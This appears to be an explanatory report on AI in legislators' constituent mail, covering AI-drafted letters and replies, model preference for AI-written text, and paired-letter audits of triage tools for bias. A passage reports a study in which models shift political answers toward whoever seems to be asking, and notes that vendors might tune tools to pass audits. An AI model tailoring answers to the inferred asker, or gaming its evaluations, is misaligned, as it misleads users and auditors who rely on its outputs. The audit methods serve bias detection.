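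How offices respond to the extra mail could matter more than the mail itself. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments made submitting harder, through measures such as fees or limits on access. Schmitz and colleagues note that such friction deters poorer and less digitally literate people most. An office that replaced its email address with a complicated web form could therefore hear less from people who had never used AI, while a chatbot helped others fill in the form. Kriner suggests that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. Polls can reach people who never write, but meetings favour people with a free evening and transport.

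### When the office replies with AI

Offices can also use AI to answer the extra letters. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes a separate project in which Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested what constituents think of such replies. Participants read several replies to a constituent's message and rated whether they could trust the legislator. AI had written one reply alone and another under close human oversight, and had helped a human write a third. Participants also saw either an ordinary human reply or a generic form letter. The researchers told only some participants which replies AI had drafted.

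The form letter did badly, while AI-assisted replies earned more trust, particularly when a person had been involved. Because models at the time often produced irrelevant text, a second experiment compared good AI replies with poor ones. According to a summary of Kreps's research from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the findings suggest that disclosure and human accountability are important.

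Most policy mail gets a form letter in reply, so an AI-written reply only has to be better than a form letter to be an improvement. The GovLab raises a more serious doubt about whether better replies would make legislators any more willing to listen. If a constituent's chatbot writes the letter and the office's software ranks, summarises and answers it, the constituent may trust the legislator more even though nobody in the office has taken in the letter's point.

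Voters may also object to AI in replies more than these experiments suggest. Davey (2026) complains in *The Slop Gap* that people use AI in almost every part of their lives but expect politicians not to use it when answering them. Davey cites criticism of Mike Reader, an MP who defends using ChatGPT for casework.

### Do models prefer AI-written letters?

Using AI to write a letter may help it more when a language model ranks the mail than when people read it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between pairs of texts about the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The texts were advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the AI-written text.

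| Item | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because AI text might be better. For products, though, most people preferred the human version. The tests did not include letters, all five models are now old, and the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item.

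The percentages also exaggerate how much style would matter in an inbox. Both texts in a pair described the same item, so they differed in little except the writing, and the model had to pick one. As with names, the preference would probably matter less when the letters are about different problems.

A constituent probably wouldn't need to guess which chatbot the office uses. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that models picked their own text only 1.9 points more often than expected, which could be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller preference for their own text remains possible. The models' preference was mostly for AI-written text in general, whichever model had produced it.

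Laurito and colleagues worry that people will have to pay for AI to avoid losing out, which they call a "gate tax". They also suggest that models may favour AI text partly because it lacks signs of a marginalised identity, though they didn't test this. If they are right, using a chatbot could help someone whose dialect would otherwise lower their letter's score, but it could also put people who keep writing in their own words at a disadvantage.

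### Rewarding polish or penalising AI

Suppose 150 people write with AI and 150 without it, their needs are equally serious on average, and staff read the 100 top-ranked letters. If the ranking doesn't favor polish, staff would read about 50 letters from each group. If polish raises a letter's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, they would read about 55 from the AI users and 45 from the others. Each extra letter read from an AI user displaces one from someone who wrote without AI. This advantage would disappear if everyone used AI equally well.

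An office might instead try to detect AI text and move it down the list. In 2023, Kreps and Kriner wrote that detectors could be close to 90 percent accurate. Models have changed a lot since, so that figure is a poor guide to current detectors. But even a detector that is wrong about 10 percent of AI-written letters and 10 percent of human-written ones will flag letters from 15 of the 150 people who wrote without help.

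Those 15 may disproportionately be people writing in a second language. If 30 of the 150 are writing in a second language, the detector could wrongly flag 9 of them (30 percent) and only 6 of the other 120 (5 percent), and still be 90 percent accurate overall. The risk is plausible because some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often rely on common words and set phrases.

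Human judgement has a similar problem. Some legislators told Kreps and Kriner that their districts were small enough for them to spot a fake from the name alone. Checking names this way would catch an invented sender, but it could also lead them to mistake a real letter for a fake if the family had just moved in, particularly if their name was uncommon in the district.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a letter came from a constituent. A second-language writer who uses a chatbot to translate a letter is still a constituent with a problem, and penalising the text would take help away from someone who especially needs it. An address check is a better way to find out whether the sender lives in the district.

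The table shows how three ways of ranking could treat people with the same problem.

| Sender | Rewards polish | Penalises suspected AI | Scores the facts of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writer without AI | High | Usually unaffected | According to need |
| Second-language writer without AI | Low | Low if wrongly flagged | According to need, if the model understands the letter |
| Second-language writer with AI | High | Low | According to need, if the chatbot kept the facts |
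| Someone using AI to exaggerate | High | Low | Too high until staff check |

Scoring the facts in each letter seems the best option, and Laurito and colleagues' method suggests a way to do it. GPT-4 reduced each original advertisement to a list of product features, leaving out the sales prose, before any model wrote a new one. An office's model could list what each sender has lost, which agency is involved and when the next deadline falls, then rank the lists without seeing the letters.

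This wouldn't completely remove the advantage of a clear letter, because a model can't list a deadline that the sender forgot to mention. When a fact is missing, the office could write back to ask for it instead of assuming the problem isn't urgent.

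## Testing a triage model for bias

An office can check its triage model with a paired-letter test, giving the model the same letter twice with only a cue about the sender changed and comparing the outputs. Audit studies of legislators work in much the same way, but an office can run the test on a model thousands of times without keeping anyone from their work. The test can't show everything that happens to real mail, so an office also needs to check its live inbox.

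### Building the letters

Test letters should be based on real ones, because invented letters are probably clearer than what people send. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real teaching applications, which they obtained from a Texas school district through a public records request. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by replacing the name, pronouns and other signs of identity throughout.

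An office could use 600 old letters, perhaps two-thirds casework and one-third policy letters. Someone would first have to replace case numbers, relatives' names and anything else that identified the writer, but leave in the spelling mistakes and digressions. A chatbot could anonymise the letters quickly, but it might also tidy the writing and remove some of the differences the auditor wants to test.

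Each letter needs versions with several cues, because Tonneau and colleagues found that different signs of the same race can lead to opposite conclusions. For their larger set of cases, Young and Matthews used ten names for each combination of race and sex, so that one odd name couldn't dominate the result. Other versions could use a dialect, the English of someone who learned it as an adult, or an address in a poorer part of the district. Policy letters also need a version that takes the opposite side in the same tone and at the same length. The facts must stay the same across versions. If the second-language version omits a deadline, for example, the model may be right to score it lower.

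Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, to check that they had noticed the cues. In most cases, more than 90 percent of the answers matched what the researchers intended. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the cue was too weak. The check is less useful for dialect, since a model can react to a dialect without recognising it.

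Testing many different letters matters more than running each one many times. Part of Young and Matthews' study used only six cases. If a patient's identity made no difference, each case would be equally likely to lean either way, and all six would lean the same way 2 times in 64, or about 3 percent of the time. Repeating the cases couldn't produce stronger evidence than that, so no result could stay statistically significant after a correction for comparing seven groups. An office that can run 600 pairs would learn more from testing 600 letters once each than from testing 6 letters 100 times each.

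### Running the whole pipeline

The auditor should put each test letter through every step that real mail goes through, with the office's own settings, because errors can also occur outside the ranking model. For example, if the address check wrongly marks a letter signed DeShawn as coming from outside the district, the ranking model never receives it, and a test of the ranking alone would find no gap. For each letter, the auditor should record its score, its rank, whether any step dismissed it, and how long staff would take to reach it.

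A letter's rank also depends on the rest of the mail. The auditor could take 200 real letters from one day, add the Jake version of a test letter and run the tool, then swap in the DeShawn version and run it again. The two versions shouldn't be in the same batch, because models often give nearly identical letters the same rank. Each version should also go in the same position in the batch, since order can affect the ranking.

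Some outputs will change even when the letter doesn't, so the auditor should also run each unchanged letter twice. If 6 percent of letters cross the cutoff between two identical runs and 8 percent cross it when the name changes, most of the movement is noise. But noise should push about as many letters up as down, so a better sign of bias is more DeShawn letters falling below the cutoff than rising above it. Young and Matthews limited the noise by giving both versions the same random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, though some services don't accept one.

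### What to measure

The table gives four measures. Groups A and B are any two groups of senders.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean score difference | Sum of (score of version A − score of version B) ÷ number of pairs |
| Ratio of rates above the cutoff | Share of A's letters above the cutoff ÷ share of B's letters above it |
| Wrongful dismissal rate, for each group | Letters that needed attention but the tool dismissed ÷ all letters that needed attention |
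| Time to reply, for each group | Letters answered within a set number of days ÷ all letters |

The mean score difference can detect small biases, but it's hard to interpret because a one-point difference may matter only for letters near the cutoff. The ratio is closer to what senders experience. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. The 2008 reply rates of 55.3 and 60.5 percent give a ratio of 0.91, which passes. But in the earlier bell-curve example, the same disadvantage gave a ratio of 0.79 when staff read only the top tenth of Jake's letters, which fails. An audit should therefore report the ratio at several cutoffs, including the one the office uses in its busiest weeks.

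Wrongful dismissals can't be counted until someone decides which letters needed attention. Caseworkers should make that decision with the senders' names hidden and without seeing the model's output.

Reply times are misleading if they leave out people who never got a reply. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups write. Staff answer 80 people in group A in an average of eight days and 50 people in group B in an average of six. Group B appears to get faster service, although half its members have had no reply. Measuring the share of all letters answered within ten days avoids this problem.

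The office should also decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, because failing to find a gap doesn't prove there isn't one. Young and Matthews treated two groups as equivalent only if the whole margin of error fell within a set limit. Their limit was one point for pain ratings on a 0-to-10 scale and 10 percentage points for opioid decisions. For mail, a limit of 10 points would be too loose, since it is nearly twice the gap between DeShawn and Jake. A limit of two points seems more reasonable.

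### When equal treatment means two things

Two of these measures can conflict when one group has greater needs. Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 letters. 200 of A's letters and 100 of B's are urgent. Staff can read 300 letters, and the model ranks letters perfectly by urgency within each group.

| Rule | Letters read from A | Letters read from B | Urgent letters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same share of each group | 150 | 150 | 50 from A, none from B |
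| Read the most urgent letters first | 200 | 100 | None |

Reading the most urgent letters first helps everyone who needs it, but the office then reads group B's letters at only half the rate of group A's, so the ranking fails the four-fifths rule. Equalising the rates leaves a quarter of group A's urgent letters unread.

A better model wouldn't remove the conflict. For each group, the rate above the cutoff is:

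rate = u × r + (1 − u) × f

Here u is the share of the group's letters that are urgent, r is the share of urgent letters above the cutoff, and f is the share of other letters above it. If the model has the same error rates for both groups, with r at 0.8 and f at 0.1, staff read 24 percent of group A's letters and 17 percent of group B's. With equal error rates, the reading rates can match only if both groups have the same share of urgent letters, or if r equals f, which would mean that the model's ranking doesn't separate urgent letters from others.

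Both versions in a paired-letter test describe the same need, so the conflict doesn't arise and equal rates are the right thing to look for. For real mail, wrongful dismissal rates are a better measure of whether an office is missing people who need help, provided the caseworkers' judgement of urgency isn't biased.

### Auditing people and auditing models

An audit study of legislators needs a lot of emails to detect a modest gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two reply rates, the standard formula is:

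emails per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure of 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (80 percent power). With rates of 60.5 and 55.3 percent, the formula gives about 1,410 emails per group, or 2,820 in all. The 2008 experiment included only 1,618 emails that named no party, and a sample of that size has about a 56 percent chance of detecting such a gap. With one email to each of the 435 members of the US House, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

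Testing a single office is harder still, because all 2,820 emails would have to go to the same staff, who would soon notice the repeated question. Butler and Broockman sent each legislator one email and kept the results anonymous. They explain that reporting how a particular office behaved would be misleading, because nobody knows how it would have answered the other versions.

An auditor can give a model both versions of a letter, as long as each run starts afresh. Comparing each letter with itself also removes the variation between letters, so the auditor needs fewer of them. Suppose changing Jake to DeShawn pushes 7.6 percent of letters below the cutoff and lifts 2.4 percent above it, a net gap of 5.2 points. About 290 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. When Young and Matthews paid to use a model, 3,120 answers cost between 7 cents and $6.81 per setting. Letters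 may be longer than their cases, but an office could still afford thousands of pairs.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues more broadly that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions. An aide who didn't answer DeShawn may not know why, or may not admit it, and nobody can repeat the decision with Jake's name on the email. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the data its designers used and the outcome they chose to predict, then change one detail of a case and see whether the result changes. But the argument depends on rules requiring organisations to keep these records and let investigators examine them.

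An auditor would need access to the triage tool, including its instructions and settings. The office would also have to keep scores and dismissals long enough for someone to check them, whereas the Foreign Office's tool deletes its data after 60 days. If an office buys a language model from a large company, it probably can't examine the training data, so it would have to rely mostly on tests with altered letters.

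The version has to stay fixed too. Young and Matthews note that companies can change hosted models without notice, so they saved the full exchange and the time of each request for every model they reached online. They also found that changing a model's settings could affect its answers far more than changing the patient did. An audit therefore covers only the version and settings tested. An office could keep a standard set of 200 pairs, rerun it after every update, and withhold it from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the tool to pass.

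### What paired letters miss

A tool can pass every paired-letter test and still serve one group badly. If its instructions put visa problems below benefit problems, the Jake and DeShawn versions of a visa letter will both rank low, and the test will show no gap. But a group that sends more visa letters will wait longer.

Old letters also come only from people who wrote to the office, so the test can't detect whether something discourages other people from writing. Testing the software also doesn't show what staff do with its ranking. Even if the ranking is fair, staff might skip some letters because of the senders' names.

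Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models political survey questions and varied what the asker said about themselves. The table shows how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 500 questions that divide the parties.

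| What the asker said | Range across six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed each model's share by no more than 5 points. The models may already have treated the questions as coming from a researcher. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. But they acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour may not explain that behaviour. The shares would also have changed little if the models didn't react to researchers.

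Sorting mail differs from giving political opinions, so the effect on a triage tool may be much smaller. Still, an office's instructions might tell the model that it works for a Republican senator, which could change which policy letters it ranks as important. The auditor should run the test letters with the office's real instructions, then change the senator's party and run the same letters again. Mixing the test letters with ordinary mail would also make them look less like a test.

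### Checks on real mail

Before adopting a tool, an office could have it score every message for a month while staff sort the mail as usual without seeing the scores. The office could then review the letters that staff answered quickly but the tool ranked near the bottom, and those the tool ranked near the top but staff answered slowly. A caseworker should judge a sample of these letters without knowing which priority came from staff and which from the tool, because a disagreement alone doesn't show which was right. The month would also show how the office treats people without AI.

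The office could find out how staff behave once they have the ranking, which a trial run hidden from them can't show. It could use the ranking in randomly chosen weeks and its old method in the others, then compare how often staff dismiss letters and how long they take to reply. This would test the staff and software together on letters from real constituents.

Once the tool is in use, staff need to read a random sample of the mail it ranks low. Suppose one group sends 1,000 letters, and staff read the top 200 and find 120 that needed attention. They then read 80 of the other 800 at random and find 4 that needed attention, which suggests about 40 among the 800. The tool therefore dismissed about 40 of the 160 letters that needed attention, a wrongful dismissal rate of 25 percent, even though only about 5 percent of its dismissals were wrong.

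That estimate is rough, since finding 4 missed letters in a sample of 80 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 10 to 100. Comparing groups takes longer, because the office would have to read about 430 dismissed letters from each group to distinguish an error rate of 5 percent in one from 10 percent in another. At 20 letters a week, that would take most of a year, so several offices using the same tool might do better to pool their samples. The office should also mix in some high-ranked letters so that the readers don't assume every letter is unimportant.

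Offices usually don't know a real sender's ethnicity, and many people would object to their representative guessing it. An office could instead compare groups it can identify without guessing, such as people who write in another language, people writing for the first time, or people whose address the software couldn't match.

### Who may run the audit

An office has the mail and the settings, but it may not have a statistician, and it has little reason to publish a bad result. The vendor has the model and an even stronger reason to report a good result. Independent researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, but without access, they can test an office only by sending it letters, which led to a serious dispute in Britain.

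These emails were the British part of the three-country experiment by Schakel and colleagues. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) describes how it went wrong. The ethics committee at King's College London first rejected the project and wanted the researchers to warn MPs and let them opt out. The researchers objected that MPs who knew about the test might behave differently. As a compromise, they agreed to tell MPs afterwards, and in November and December 2020 they sent two short emails to each of the 650 MPs.

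MPs reacted angrily when they found out. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record, has the exchanges. In its *Wednesday 24th February 2021* (2021), the Labour MP Sarah Owen said her office's workload had risen by more than 300 percent and called the study "a gross exploitation" of taxpayer-funded staff time. The Deputy Speaker, Dame Eleanor Laing, agreed and reminded MPs that they could withdraw their data. The next day, according to the site's *Business of the House Debate* (2021), the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, said he had written to the college about its "totally unacceptable" conduct. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House, called writing under a false name "dishonest" and "cheating".

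It is less clear whether the Speaker threatened the researchers with contempt. The House reported in 2026 that he had claimed the study "might be a contempt of the House". He didn't use the word "contempt" in his remarks to the Commons that day or in the parts of his letter quoted in the BBC's *Fake emails sent to MPs totally unacceptable*. But the letter objected to research that "impedes MPs in performing their functions", which is close to the definition of contempt in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. That definition includes obstructing or impeding members in their duties, so the later account is plausible. Even so, the Speaker's suggestion would not settle the matter. Something becomes a contempt only if the Commons votes to declare it one, as a contributor to a Hansard Society podcast explained when discussing ministers, and there is no sign that MPs held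 such a vote over the emails.

In Parallel Parliament's *Chris Green* (2021), Green, a Conservative MP, cites an estimate that the emails took up 650 hours of caseworkers' time, or half an hour for each of the 1,300 emails. That seems high, since among MPs who stayed in the study, 26 percent never answered and 54 percent replied asking for an address. The figure may include time spent on the debriefing and its aftermath, or it may be a guess of one hour per MP. The objection about timing is stronger than the one about wasted time, because staff were dealing with constituents in serious trouble during a pandemic.

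King's College apologised for the extra work and distress but defended the method. Welch, writing as the college's interim head in *Research into MPs' responsiveness to constituents*, called the method valid but said the timing should have received more thought. Campbell and Bolet also regret the timing, and they regret letting junior colleagues send the emails, because those colleagues received some of the angry replies.

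The German and Dutch parts of the experiment didn't require a debriefing, and nobody exposed them. The researchers who told their subjects the truth got into the most trouble. A planned Danish study didn't go ahead because the university wanted the researchers to tell politicians afterwards and use data only from those who agreed. Campbell and Bolet conclude that audits of elected officials shouldn't require informed consent.

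Bischof and colleagues take a stricter view. They accept that researchers often can't tell politicians they are being studied in an audit, but argue that researchers can and should avoid inventing constituents. Campbell and Bolet reply that their design would have needed about 1,300 real people, many of whom would have had to pretend to have a different job or background.

A review led by Chris Skidmore, a former universities minister, concluded that researchers should use deception only when "no feasible and rigorous alternative is available" (King's College London, *Research into MPs' responsiveness to constituents*, 2022). Researchers studying an AI ranking have such an alternative because they can test a copy of the tool, which deceives nobody and takes no caseworker's time. If offices and vendors allow this, researchers will find it hard to justify sending fake letters to test the software,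 but a refusal would strengthen the case for sending them. Fake letters might still be the only way for an outsider to learn what staff do with the ranked list.

Testing a copy of the triage model raises a privacy problem, because the best test letters come from real people who wrote about illness, debt or immigration. A legislature's own digital service may be best placed to run the tests. It could collect anonymised letters from offices that agree to take part, test each product with the settings those offices use, and publish the results by product without naming any legislator.

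## What legislators owe the people who write to them

A paired-letter test can show that a triage tool ranks supporters above opponents, or visa cases below benefit cases. Whether that is a fault depends on what legislators owe the people who write to them. Swedish officials must answer everyone and treat them equally, while American policymakers have no constitutional duty even to listen.

### Sweden's duty to reply

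*The Administrative Procedure Act* (2017), which the Government of Sweden has published in English, requires Swedish authorities to be objective and impartial and to give people the help they need "without unnecessary delay". The amount of help depends partly on the person's need. If a request is unclear, the authority should first help the sender correct it, and it must arrange translation if someone who doesn't know Swedish needs it to look after their rights. These rules would have helped Tesfaye Woldemariam, whose email to the British Foreign Office, an invented example, was partly in Amharic and asked no clear question.

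The Act applies to administrative authorities and courts, so it doesn't govern how members of the Swedish parliament treat their mail. Experiments on Swedish officials can still show what happens in offices that have a duty to reply.

Adman and Jansson (2017), in *A field experiment on ethnic discrimination among local Swedish public officials*, emailed municipalities with questions about preschool places, using male and female names that sounded either Swedish or Arabic. Emails with Arabic names got fewer replies and fewer direct answers, but these differences, though fairly large, were not statistically significant. Officials' replies to people with Swedish names were friendlier and more welcoming.

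*Ethnic Discrimination in Contacts with Public Authorities* (Ahmed and Hammarstedt, 2019) used only two senders, fathers named Mattias Hansson and Mohamed Hassan. There were only 290 municipalities to write to, and splitting the emails among four kinds of sender would have made gaps between them hard to detect. Each municipality got one short email asking how to find a preschool place for a five-year-old. Three addresses failed, which left 287 municipalities.

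| Outcome | Mattias Hansson | Mohamed Hassan |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, including an automatic one | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| A reply that answered the question | 97.2% | 91.5% |
| Greeting by name, among replies that answered the question | 48.9% | 23.8% |

Almost everyone got a reply, and the small gap in the first row could easily be due to chance. But the 5.7-point gap in real answers is about as large as the gap between DeShawn and Jake in 2008, even though the Swedish offices were far more responsive. Twelve of Mohamed's 142 emails went without a real answer, compared with four of Mattias's 145. Those counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in greetings is much harder to attribute to chance.

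A third experiment suggests that some of this may be about class. Adman and Larsson Taghizadeh (2020), in *Public officials' treatment of minority clients*, emailed all 290 municipalities to ask about school places. They chose the Swedish name Kevin Andersson because school staff associated "Kevin" with low income and education, much as they did common Arabic names. Municipalities answered 91 percent of the emails, and there was no significant gap between Kevin and Abdelhakim Hassan, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one. Half the emails were signed "Certified Dentist". Of the four questions asked, officials answered almost half a question more on average for the dentists, and they were 13 percentage points more likely to welcome them. Spelling mistakes and informal wording made no clear difference.

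The largest of these experiments covered 3,430 school principals. *Discrimination in Marketized Welfare Services* reports clear signs of ethnic and class discrimination, particularly in the quality of replies. According to The Local's *Schools in Sweden discriminate against parents with Arabic names* (2022), schools replied to parents with Arabic names at a similar rate to other parents, but were 3.2 percentage points less likely to tell them that places were available.

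None of these experiments can show how much the law raises reply rates, because it applied to every municipality. They do show that a high reply rate can coexist with unequal help. A legislature that required its members to answer all their mail would face the same problem. AI would make formal compliance easier, because an office could instantly acknowledge every letter without changing which ones staff read first.

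### No constitutional right to be heard

In the United States, the rights to speak, associate and petition don't require policymakers "to listen or respond to individuals' communications on public issues", as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984). Minnesota required public employers to hold formal policy discussions with their professional staff, but only through the staff's chosen representative, in this case a union. Twenty community college instructors who weren't union members sued, and the Court ruled against them.

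One reason was that government makes so many decisions affecting so many people that it would probably grind to a halt if the Constitution dictated whose views it had to hear. O'Connor also thought that judges couldn't define or enforce a right to be heard without intruding heavily on the other branches of government. In her view, people who think officials are unresponsive should show it "principally at the polls".

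The ruling is broad, but it concerns policy advice. It doesn't address someone whose benefits have stopped, and it doesn't permit an office to ignore people because of their race. The instructors had also argued that Minnesota denied them equal protection. The Court rejected this because the state had a rational reason to want to hear a single majority view from its staff, and nothing in the case called for the stricter scrutiny that normally applies when a government sorts people by race. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but found the opinion too broad. He thought officials' freedom to choose whom they hear should depend on the kind of decision they are making.

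Congress has set itself a stricter standard for casework. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), members' obligations are "to all constituents equally", and a person's political support, party or donations should not affect whether members help them or how well. The rule dates from a 1970 advisory opinion, and the House Ethics Committee (1999) restated it in a memorandum to members. Constituents have no constitutional right to an answer when they write about a bill, but House rules entitle them to equal treatment when they ask for help with a federal agency.

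### Four standards and three letters

Suppose three messages reach a legislator's office on the same morning. A woman who lives in the district but can't vote writes that her husband's visa expires in nine days and the immigration agency has lost his renewal application. A longtime supporter sends a careful two-page letter opposing a clause in a farm bill. The third message is one of 700 copies of a campaign email in favour of a housing bill.

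The political scientist Robert Dahl described democracy as government that keeps responding to its citizens' preferences and treats them as political equals. Sidney Verba, who studied participation in American politics, also made equal consideration central to democracy. On this view, a legislator who gives someone's interests less weight because of who they are has failed to treat them as an equal, even if the policy turns out well. Legislators can still act faster for someone whose visa is about to expire, but they shouldn't read a supporter's letter before an opponent's because of the supporter's loyalty.

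Verba's research also shows that better-off people take part in politics more, so an office can consider all letters equally without considering all constituents equally. Considering constituents equally might require the office to seek out people who never write.

Ranking letters by need means spending staff time where it will help most. An hour spent on the visa case might keep a family together, whereas the farm letter will be just as useful next week if the vote is a month away. This is a strong rule for casework because need doesn't depend on votes, party or eloquence. But someone has to judge need, and people who exaggerate theirs may gain. The rule also helps little when two people disagree about a bill.

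In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin defined representing as acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them. In her view, legislators may go against their constituents' wishes, but they need a good reason and should be able to explain it. So if the farm letter describes a flaw that nobody in the office has noticed, someone should read it, whoever wrote it. The 700 campaign emails show that many people care about housing, and staff can learn that by reading one copy and counting the rest. Pitkin's standard doesn't require a personal reply to each sender, but an office would fail it if its sorting kept objections from ever reaching the legislator.

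Others would let legislators choose which letters to prioritise. Voters elect people with a party and a programme, and a member who promised to fix housing has good reason to spend more time on letters about it. Specialising can make a legislator more effective, and supporters may be best placed to notice when a member breaks a promise. Minnesota's freedom to choose its advisers rests on similar reasoning. The weakness of this view is that constituents can't easily take their problems elsewhere. If the woman's representative ignores her because she can't vote, she can try a senator, but she can't switch to another representative.

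| Standard | Visa case | Supporter's letter | Campaign email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Ahead of less urgent cases, whoever sent them | Level with a similar letter from an opponent | Each sender counts, but a batch reply is enough |
| Priority to need | First | After urgent cases | After urgent cases |
| Responsiveness | Help, since she is one of the represented | Read closely if it adds something new | Read one copy and report the number |
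| Legislator's freedom | Wherever the legislator chooses | May go first | May go first or get no answer |

The three letters can be read in six orders. If need takes priority, only the two orders that put the visa case first are acceptable. If legislators have complete freedom, they may use any of the six. Equal consideration restricts the reasons for an order more than the order itself. Under this standard, an office may read the farm letter before the campaign email because the farm letter contains a new argument, but not because the office's database marks its writer as a supporter.

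Each standard therefore needs its own test. Auditors could test equal consideration with paired letters, and priority to need by measuring how often the tool wrongly dismisses letters. To test responsiveness, they could put a new objection into a batch of ordinary mail and check whether it appears in the summary. If legislators may favour whomever they like, auditors can test only whether the tool follows their instructions.

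### Why casework needs a stricter rule

Much of the disagreement between these standards goes away if offices treat casework and policy letters differently. When 700 people write about visa problems, each needs help with their own case, and helping one leaves 699 without help. An unread policy letter is a smaller loss if someone else has made the same argument, and a legislator who reads one of 700 identical emails about a bill learns nearly everything the others contain.

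Party also matters more for policy letters than for casework. How an applicant votes has nothing to do with whether an agency lost a file, but a legislator's views on a farm bill do depend on party, and it's hard to object to a member who spends longer discussing the bill with allies. The best rule for casework is probably to rank requests by need and treat people in equal need the same. For policy letters, a legislator could have some freedom to choose issues, as long as opposing views still get through. A member who hears only from supporters may misjudge the district and will miss the objections that Pitkin's standard is meant to bring in.

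Some letters don't fit this division. The woman whose disability payments stopped in April also wrote about a bill, so her message belongs in both queues. Repeated casework can also be political evidence. Forty lost visa files in a month suggest that the agency needs investigating, and a legislator who saw only the policy mail might never learn of them.

### Choosing an order

An office still has to use these principles to rank its mail. Suppose, as before, that 300 individually written letters arrive each week and staff can read 200 closely.

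Reading letters in order of arrival can fail people with urgent problems, though it seems fair because nobody's identity or writing style matters. The backlog grows by 100 letters a week, so after ten weeks 1,000 letters are waiting and a new one will wait five weeks for its turn. The letter from the woman whose husband's visa expires in nine days would be read far too late. Arrival order also favours people who hear about a bill early, often because a campaign group has alerted them.

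Ranking by urgency gets help to people with urgent problems in time, but it can leave less urgent letters unread indefinitely. An office could raise a letter's score the longer it waits. If each week added one point on a ten-point scale, a letter that started at 4 would tie with a new letter scored 7 after three weeks. This works if the office only occasionally receives more letters than its staff can read. If it receives 100 too many every week, old routine letters will eventually start to displace new urgent ones.

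A lottery gives every letter the same two-in-three chance of being read, so it is a poor way to handle an urgent request about an expiring visa but a good way to learn what people think. President Barack Obama, in a well-known example of a leader sampling the mail, read ten letters a day. The sample wasn't truly random, because his staff chose the letters to reflect what people were writing about. Staff who choose letters by hand can include unusual stories, but their choices also reflect their own idea of what is typical.

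Ten letters is also a small sample. In the earlier housing-bill example, 30 of 1,000 emails came from mobile-home residents who feared eviction. Ten letters drawn at random would miss all of them about 74 percent of the time, and fifty would miss them all about 21 percent of the time. An office could improve the odds by grouping the 700 campaign copies first and drawing mainly from the letters people wrote themselves.

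An office can combine these methods by reserving reading time. If 100 of the week's 300 letters are casework and 200 are about policy, staff could read all the casework in order of urgency and 80 randomly chosen policy letters. They could spend the remaining time on 20 letters that the software had marked as needing no reply. Everyone who wrote about policy would have at least a 40 percent chance of a close reading, whatever their name or party. A member who cares most about housing could reserve 20 of the 80 policy places for letters about it and tell constituents about the choice.

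The division has to change with the mail. In a week with 190 casework letters, the same plan would leave almost no time for policy, and the office would have to decide whether a routine request for a flag or a tour should come before an argument about a bill. The legislator should make that decision, which software can then apply.

### Who could enforce a standard

In *Knight*, the Supreme Court relied on voters to hold unresponsive officials to account. Voters can punish a legislator who is known for ignoring people, but they can't see how an office ranks its mail. Someone who gets no answer doesn't know whether the office ignored everyone or only people like them. The woman with the visa problem can't vote at all. Offices don't seem to take much advantage of this, at least in the United States, where Gell-Redman and colleagues found that senders who admitted not voting got no fewer replies.

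Chamber rules apply to members more directly. The House already forbids party favouritism in casework, so the House Ethics Committee could state that the rule also applies when software chooses which cases staff see first. Enforcing it would be harder, because a complaint about one unanswered letter proves little and evidence of a pattern would have to come from the office's own records. The Senate's approach is looser. Its ethics manual lists factors for senators to weigh when donors ask for help but requires no particular procedure, according to *Senators Take Care When Helping Contributors* (Davidson, 2012).

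Purchasing terms may be the most practical way to regulate mail software. The House already approves this software through contracts with detailed requirements, so it could refuse to buy a ranking feature unless the vendor let independent testers run paired letters through it and kept a record of dismissed messages. One contract would then cover every office that used the product. It wouldn't cover staffers who paste letters into a general chatbot or offices that change the settings after the test, so the House's existing AI policy would have to address those cases.

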